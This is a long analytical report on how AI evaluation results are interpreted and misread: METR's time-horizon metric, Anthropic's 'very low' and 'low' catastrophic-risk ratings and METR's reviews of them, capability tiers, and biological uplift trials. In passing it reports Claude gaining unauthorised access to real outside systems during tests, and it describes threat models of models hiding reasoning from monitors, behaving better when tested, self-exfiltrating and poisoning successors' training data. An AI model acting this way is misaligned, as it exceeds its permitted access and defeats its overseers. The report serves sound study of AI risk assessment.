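| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Using private tasks only and adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows that Opus 4.6's horizon would have been three hours shorter if it had never failed a short task, even though it would have been a better model. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. More very long tasks would constrain the curve better, but none in the set takes a person more than 30 hours.

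The adjustment for errors matters because the human times vary widely. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than estimated, and this error inflates the longest horizons. METR considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain and can't rule out that the true effect is zero.

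About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, although most models' horizons barely changed. Almost all the drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can change a model's horizon.

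Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried gave shorter 50% horizons than the published ones, but they generally stayed within the published confidence intervals. This is reassuring about the intervals, but they are also wide.

### Is the trend more reliable?

METR defends the time horizon by arguing that its trend matters more than any single value. Kwa considers the paper's most important results to be the doubling time of six to seven months and the projection that horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

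A systematic error in task lengths affects METR's individual horizons more than its doubling times. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

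An error that grows with task length is more serious because it would distort the trend. Kwa passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because people had not timed most of the longer tasks. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. The public data can't settle whether it did.

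The recent trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The January update cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (110 days) and reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed longer tasks because values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set, as it had noted on its results page in May 2026.

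Time horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month in less than ten months, rather than in 2030. The long-run trend was therefore a poor guide to 2026, even though it was robust to measurement error.

The 27-hour figure applies to work that can be checked. Models did worse when METR tested them on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six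 models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a separate index of model capabilities, so the gap is stronger evidence against applying the chart to everyday research than against METR's measurements. Naam also credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it.

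### Who has misread it

Kwa's first correction addresses a misreading that is easy to find. *AI Task Horizons*, a page from an online course, describes METR's data as predictions about "how long AI agents can operate before encountering failures". METR answers "No" to almost exactly this interpretation in the first item on its list of common questions.

*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), an article on the website of the British radio station Coast FM, cites METR for the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The article does say that the chart is about software development, but the measure that doubled is the length of task at which models succeed half the time. On the illustrative curve, doubling this horizon from 289 to 578 minutes raises the success rate on a 289-minute task only from 50% to 73%, and on a one-hour task only from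 91% to 96%.

Both are documented misreadings. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is a milder case. It describes the measure as the "longest task that the model can complete", which leaves out the success rate, but then explains the method correctly.

Most reports of the more dramatic misreadings are second-hand. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have used the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, that people worried about safety have used it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. It adds that the chart measures neither job losses nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says many people took the original paper to predict that AI would be ready to automate much of the economy within five years. These accounts are plausible,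 but they describe groups and do not identify anyone whose reasoning a reader could check.

MIT Technology Review called METR's time horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson then wrote a guide to the misunderstandings.

None of the documented misreadings of METR's chart comes from an official or an investor, though governments have had plenty of opportunity to misread it. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

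### Did METR's caveats change the reporting?

METR has been unusually open about the weaknesses of its metric. It publishes uncertainty intervals, logs its corrections and has responded to the common misreadings. Some people who use the numbers have taken up these caveats. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster revises earlier expectations after METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but adds "I don't take the specific number literally". The forecaster cites two limitations that METR also acknowledges: there are few very long tasks, and many of their lengths are guesses.

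Press coverage has become more accurate, mainly about what the chart covers. An April 2026 article in The Star explains that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research, and a November headline in Newsroom America says that AI lags on judgement. Both appeared after Kwa's note, although MIT Technology Review's criticism may have influenced the coverage as much as anything METR published.

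Summaries of a time horizon can omit the success rate and the confidence interval. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate. It also says this length doubled every four months, whereas METR's headline result in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Specialist sources can leave out details too. The description of AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes at 50% success, but omits the confidence interval.

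METR's presentation probably contributes to this. It reports horizons to the minute even when the confidence interval runs from under two hours to more than 20, and "4 hours 49 minutes" is much easier to repeat than the range. Researchers have run experiments to test whether readers make good use of such intervals when they see them.

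## Anthropic's risk ratings of "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates the risk of catastrophe from its own AI in words, mainly in risk reports that assess all its models and safeguards together. In February 2026 it rated most threats "very low", and in August it raised the rating for misaligned AI to "low". Anthropic gives no probabilities for these ratings, and its explanation of them depends partly on a comparison with other developers. Readers could easily mistake them for measurements of absolute risk because, unlike an AILuminate grade or a METR time horizon, they have no stated reference point.

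### The ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates four threats:

| Threat | What could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Models speed up technical research so much that they upset the balance of power, or pursue dangerous goals of their own | Very low |
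| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to obtain such weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The ratings don't cover bad medical advice or help with a scam, even if Claude gives either one often.

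Anthropic uses the words loosely even within this report. Its table rates three threats "very low" and one "low", but the next sentence describes all four risks as low. Anthropic then concludes that its work so far passes a "societal cost-benefit test", the result of which depends heavily on how low the risk is. Many people would call both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance very low, but if a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the first means a million expected deaths and the second means a thousand.

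### What the words rest on

The summary of the February report gives no probability or time period for any rating, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" refers to a year or to the whole time a model is in use. For sabotage, Anthropic describes the likelihood with two examples. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, but highly plausible if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

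The discussion of sabotage includes one percentage, which is a relative increase. Anthropic prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. This figure describes how much damage sabotage would do if it happened, not how likely it is to happen.

Anthropic supports its ratings with arguments, and for sabotage it makes four main claims about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The first is that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and the second is that tests of the model's behaviour found none. The third is that the model could not have undermined those tests, and the fourth is that it had limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace or to complete long tasks. Anthropic also cites its monitoring and security measures, then considers eight ways a disaster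 could happen, such as a model copying itself out of the company's computers or poisoning the training data of its successors.

In August, Anthropic made the structure of the argument more explicit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly meaning that a model acts on aims a reasonable person would object to. It divides misalignment into kinds, according to whether anyone knows about it and how widely it occurs, and calculates the risk from each kind in the same way:

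risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The formula requires numbers, but Anthropic states its claims in words. It considers severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown "very unlikely", and says the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" leaves 40% of the harm in place, the expected harm is 2% of the full harm. If the same words mean 0.1% and 20%, it is 0.02%, a hundred times smaller. Psychologists have long known that people attach very different numbers to words like these.

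Anthropic has a reasonable case for avoiding numbers. No record of AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate a frequency, and a figure such as 0.03% would suggest knowledge that Anthropic doesn't have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It therefore asks developers for a "strong argument" that their systems are safe.

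A wide range, such as "between one in a million and one in a thousand per year", would avoid most of the false precision. It would still be a judgement, but readers could compare it with other risks and see whether the next report had changed it.

### "Marginal" and "absolute" risk

Anthropic considers both the "marginal" and the "absolute" risk of each threat. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

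This is an unusual meaning of "absolute". Medical researchers can count the events behind an absolute risk, but Anthropic's "absolute" risk describes a hypothetical industry in which all the other developers use Anthropic's methods. Unless that industry existed, no one could measure the risk by counting events, even in principle.

These quantities can be far apart. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic's systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the systems of each of the other four developers have a 1% chance, and these risks are independent.

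| Quantity | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Actual risk from all five developers | 4.04% |
| Risk from the other four alone | 3.94% |
| Anthropic's "marginal" risk | 0.10 percentage points |
| "Absolute" risk, with five developers like Anthropic | 0.50% |

The "absolute" figure is about an eighth of the actual risk and five times what Anthropic adds. Someone who read "absolute risk across the industry" as the total danger from AI would be far too reassured. If Anthropic were the most careless of the five, the same reader would be too alarmed.

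Asking about the hypothetical is still worthwhile because it prevents a company from excusing its practices by pointing to worse ones. thezvi welcomes Anthropic's coverage of both readings. But the February summary table has a single rating for each threat, with no label showing which reading it reflects.

Anthropic also uses "absolute" in a second sense. The introduction to its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to "our models' absolute risk levels", meaning the risk from Anthropic's own models, without any assumption about other companies.

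### Why Anthropic changed its policy

The phrase about "our models" describes a commitment Anthropic gave up. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself, though it makes some commitments that apply if it is confident that other developers are doing the same.

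Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so one company can't keep it low by itself. If a careful company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

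The same reasoning supports looking at marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, holding back one more model does little to stop them. Supporters of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made this argument earlier. They said a model should be compared with what a person could already do using a search engine or an existing model. Otherwise, critics could blame a model for providing information that was in any library.

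Background risk keeps rising, and this can lower a developer's marginal risk. In the invented example, suppose the other four developers become careless and each one's annual risk rises from 1% to 5%. The total risk rises from about 4% to about 19%, while Anthropic's marginal risk falls slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08 percentage points. Anthropic would appear to have improved if judged on marginal risk alone.

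The problem is worse for misuse risks. The first freely available model that gives real help with a biological weapon adds a great deal of risk, but a second model that gives the same help adds little. If each developer compares its model with the best one already available, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing.

Anthropic's assessment of "absolute" risk partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't fall when competitors get worse. A company that examined only its marginal risk would miss the rise in risk. But under version 3.0, a high "absolute" risk does not by itself require Anthropic to stop, and the company weighs the risks against the benefits of continuing.

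### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic had used nearly the same phrase for several generations of models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that models deployed in summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

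In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable frontier model to date. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic judged the model's overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

The risk had therefore risen while the rating stayed the same. "Higher" is a relative result that does not specify the size of the increase, which could have been a tenth or tenfold. A higher risk also does not imply that a model behaves worse. People give a more capable model harder work and more access, so it can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous.

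In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rated the alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25. Less than two months later, the difference between the two ratings was in the news.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of July 15. It renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and changed its risk rating to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the change in rating to "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

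Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30, after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. It found the fourth in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

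These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they matter to the rating because Anthropic's argument depends on the company noticing dangerous behaviour. thezvi objects that Anthropic did not notice the first three until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. The clean result of the wider search is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, but it came after the report.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims still pointed to a "very low" risk, and the company chose "low" out of caution. This is a sound way to treat uncertainty if risk means expected harm. Suppose a company is 99% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 1% possibility that its monitoring doesn't work and the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 2 in 10,000. If a discovery raises the company's doubt from 1% to 10%, the overall chance rises to about 11 in 10,000, even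 though the models haven't changed.

A reader who saw only the ratings would misunderstand how Anthropic's assessment changed. Anthropic judged in April that the risk had increased but kept the same rating, then changed the rating in August because it had become less sure.

The two risk reports also defined the sabotage threat differently. The February report included "more innocent mistakes" by a model in high-stakes situations, while the August report, by thezvi's account, explicitly excludes honest mistakes. The models changed too, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 and a more capable internal system that Anthropic calls Model 2. The rating rose from "very low" to "low" as the threat was narrowed and the models became more powerful, so readers can't tell from the ratings how much any one of these changes mattered.

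### The other ratings that moved

Anthropic changed its rating for automated R&D as well as misalignment. In February, it rated the risk from automated R&D as "very low". A Benzinga story on the investor site Webull reports that the August rating was "low", and that Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, mistakenly says that automated R&D "stays" at low. The mistake is easy to make because the sentence after the February report's table of ratings describes all four risks as low.

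The same post says that Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but the new rating is no higher than "low". Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the filters were not running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published the "very low but not negligible" rating in February.

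One of the four cybersecurity incidents also predates the February report. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the report's main focus. A rating like "very low" depends on what the developer knows at the time, and in February Anthropic did not know relevant facts about both its filters and its model.

### How the press reported the August change

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* accurately reported that the risk of the most serious harms was still low, but higher than before, and gave the cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The Next Web was also accurate, though it argued that most coverage had led with the wrong part of the report and that the missing weapons filters were more serious.

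Axios had been less careful in February, when its article *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave the risk from Opus 4.6 acting largely on its own as "low, but not negligible", omitting Anthropic's "very". Anyone who remembered that article would have been puzzled to read in August that the risk had risen to "low", since Axios had already called it low.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) made a larger mistake. It said "Threat Model 1" covered catastrophic harms such as biological weapons, "Threat Model 2" covered "smaller hazards" such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, and Anthropic had raised the rating for the second.

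The first threat model in Anthropic's August report is misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the claims about it concern catastrophic harm. Anthropic's later system card also describes the new rating as one for "the risk of catastrophic harm". A model could cause a catastrophe by tampering with an organisation's systems, but SiliconANGLE mentioned only the tampering. Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the omission, since the August definition of the threat refers to "significantly harmful" outcomes, while the February definition referred to "catastrophic" ones.

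SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) summarised the SiliconANGLE article for cybersecurity professionals. It repeated the two categories, the phrase "smaller hazards" and a wrong date for the disclosure of the incidents (June instead of July 30). SC Media named its source, but anyone relying on the summary would conclude that Anthropic had become slightly more worried about a minor problem.

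*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, made the news more alarming by presenting one possible motive as fact. It says that Anthropic will not release Model 2 because of increased concern about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic's explanation to Axios was that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. That statement doesn't rule out other motives, and thezvi thinks the model could be either too specialised or too dangerous to release. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views.

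SiliconANGLE attached the rating to the wrong harm, and the OECD summary gave an unsupported reason for a decision, but none of these documented errors involves mistaking a relative result for an absolute one. None of the articles calls Anthropic's models safe. Anthropic's definitions could lead readers to mistake "absolute" risk for a measured probability of disaster, but none of these articles makes that mistake. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Axios mentions the marginal and absolute readings, although SiliconANGLE does turn the February rating into a "very low" chance.

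### METR's reviews

METR, the non-profit that developed the time horizon metric, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating every time, but its reservations became more serious.

| Date of review | What METR reviewed | Rating METR agreed with | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Some claims about hidden reasoning may be overconfident |
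| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Automated R&D, February report | Very low | The evidence in the report is inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | The report is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated R&D, August report | Low | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

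METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the most favourable. METR graded each major claim separately on the quality of its information and reasoning and on whether METR agreed, so it could accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it. It found the evidence "rigorous enough in total" to support Anthropic's conclusion. It disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could act on bad aims by a kind of instinct, without spelling them out in the written reasoning that Anthropic monitors. METR thought this possible but unlikely to lead to significant sabotage, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

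Like Anthropic, METR used the rating words loosely, describing the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment.

By March 2026, METR (2026) had more doubts. It worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised that it was being tested, which would weaken Anthropic's main evidence about the model's goals. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It still agreed with the rating, but said its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

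That kind of evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. A few weeks without incident also provide almost no direct evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. They are reassuring only if smaller incidents would probably come first and somebody would notice them. When METR wrote its review, nobody had noticed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. The break-in happened during testing, so METR's statement about public use remains correct, but the case shows how long an incident can go undetected.

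The May review contains the clearest example of a gap between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated R&D was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey about how people used Claude. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it fully automated it.

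METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The headline "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been true, but readers would naturally have taken it as endorsing Anthropic's argument.

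Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the rating that had made the news in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A rating that depends on limited capabilities has less support with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay as good.

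These reviews have limited independence. Anthropic could veto the October 2026 review and redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing and METR says its conclusions did not change. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had much more access for the last review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But Anthropic had concluded that its models did not meet its threshold for automated R&D, and METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set in advance.

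## Capability tiers and the uplift trials behind them

The threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed is one of many that AI companies have set for themselves. A capability tier is a named level in a developer's safety framework, and the developer is supposed to apply a set of safeguards when a model reaches it. The developer defines the level, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has reached it. Names such as "High" and "Critical" record the company's judgement about what a model can do and which precautions it therefore needs, although they sound like grades of danger.

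### What ASL-3, High and Critical mean

Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 adds filters that check conversations in real time and security designed to stop sophisticated thieves other than states. Anthropic says the ASL-3 measures against misuse target only CBRN weapons.

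The trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. "ASL" originally referred to both models and safeguards. Since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Strictly speaking, "ASL-3" now describes the safeguards Anthropic applies to a model, not the model itself.

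OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It requires safeguards before a High model is released, and for Critical models it also requires them during development.

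### Tiers assigned because of doubt

A company can apply a tier's safeguards without having shown that the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic relies mostly on "rule-out" evaluations, which aim to show that a model falls below a threshold. A poor score is evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a good score means only that Anthropic can no longer rule it out. "Rule-in" evaluations, which could show that a model has reached the threshold, are harder to run because they usually involve trials with people.

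Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 but not for ASL-3. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required the extra protection, and it might remove that protection if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI was in a similar position on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI had more evidence by September 1, after Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model meets the Critical threshold and is the first that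 OpenAI has placed there.

Astra's "Critical" rating was based on uncertainty about its capabilities in August and on a finding in September. Acting on uncertainty is sensible when the possible harm is large, but it means that a tier depends on both what a model can do and how much its developer knows. A company may apply stricter safeguards because its model has improved or because its tests have become too easy to determine what the model can do.

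### The trial behind ASL-3

One result that kept Anthropic from ruling out ASL-3 came from an uplift trial, which compares people given an AI model against a control group. Few companies had published such trials by July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it covered.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

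| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

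No group could have reached the upper threshold, a fivefold improvement, because five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. The threshold would have been attainable only if the control group had scored 20% or less. Anthropic also offered an alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, the group with Claude would have needed 105%.

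The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. With the same 63% for Opus 4, the ratio would have been about 1.7 if the control group had scored 13 points higher, at 38%, and above 5 if it had scored 13 points lower. Better search engines or more diligent volunteers could lower the ratio without any change to Claude.

The ratio is also imprecise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, classifies Anthropic's analysis as descriptive. Anthropic reports the scores with ± figures but doesn't say alongside them what those figures mean. If they are standard deviations, which measure the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, assuming nine people per group. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, it runs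 from about 0.8 to 7.6. Both intervals include 2.8, so the data can't show whether the true ratio was above or below it.

The ratio compares scores for written plans, so even a precise ratio would not measure the change in the probability of an attack. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic calls such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. The company says it is unsure how measured uplift translates into the real world and uses a probabilistic model to estimate this.

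The real effect could be much larger or smaller than a factor of 2.5. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, all essential, and a model raises the chance of completing each from 25% to 63%. The chance of finishing the project rises from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase. But if the project also requires a skill that nobody involved has and the model can't teach, the chance is zero with or without the model. Estimating the number of attacks also requires knowing how many people try.

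### Newer trials

The largest public trial in a laboratory found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They worked without human guidance, and the AI models ran without their safety filters.

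Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result leaves open whether AI helps novices, because so few people finished that the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and made more progress at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

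Another 2026 trial found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group. Its 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Both trials used models from around mid-2025, so neither can show what the far more capable models of late 2026 could do.

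*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with a different kind of control group. To measure the marginal risk of releasing Beam, an AI model, its developer compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the developer concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

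That conclusion is a documented misreading of a relative result. If both models doubled a novice's chance of success, a comparison between them would show no difference. Low scores in both groups might show that neither model enabled novices to write a workable plan. But uplift means improvement over people who have no such model, and the trial didn't compare Beam with that baseline. The developer also acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier, which are reasons to draw a weaker conclusion.

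| Trial | Control group | Task | Result with AI, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Internet only | Written plan | 2.53 times the score |
| Trial with 57 novices | Internet only | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | Internet only | Laboratory work | 0.79 times the completion rate |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Kimi K3 | Written plan | No significant difference |

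All four results are called "uplift", but ranking them by size would be meaningless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates, or the direction of the effect.

### Do the results justify the tiers?

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) mainly criticizes companies for publishing test results and a conclusion about safety without explaining how one leads to the other. For example, OpenAI said its o3 model was "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would put it in the High capability tier. The model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the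 High threshold, or what score would have put it above.

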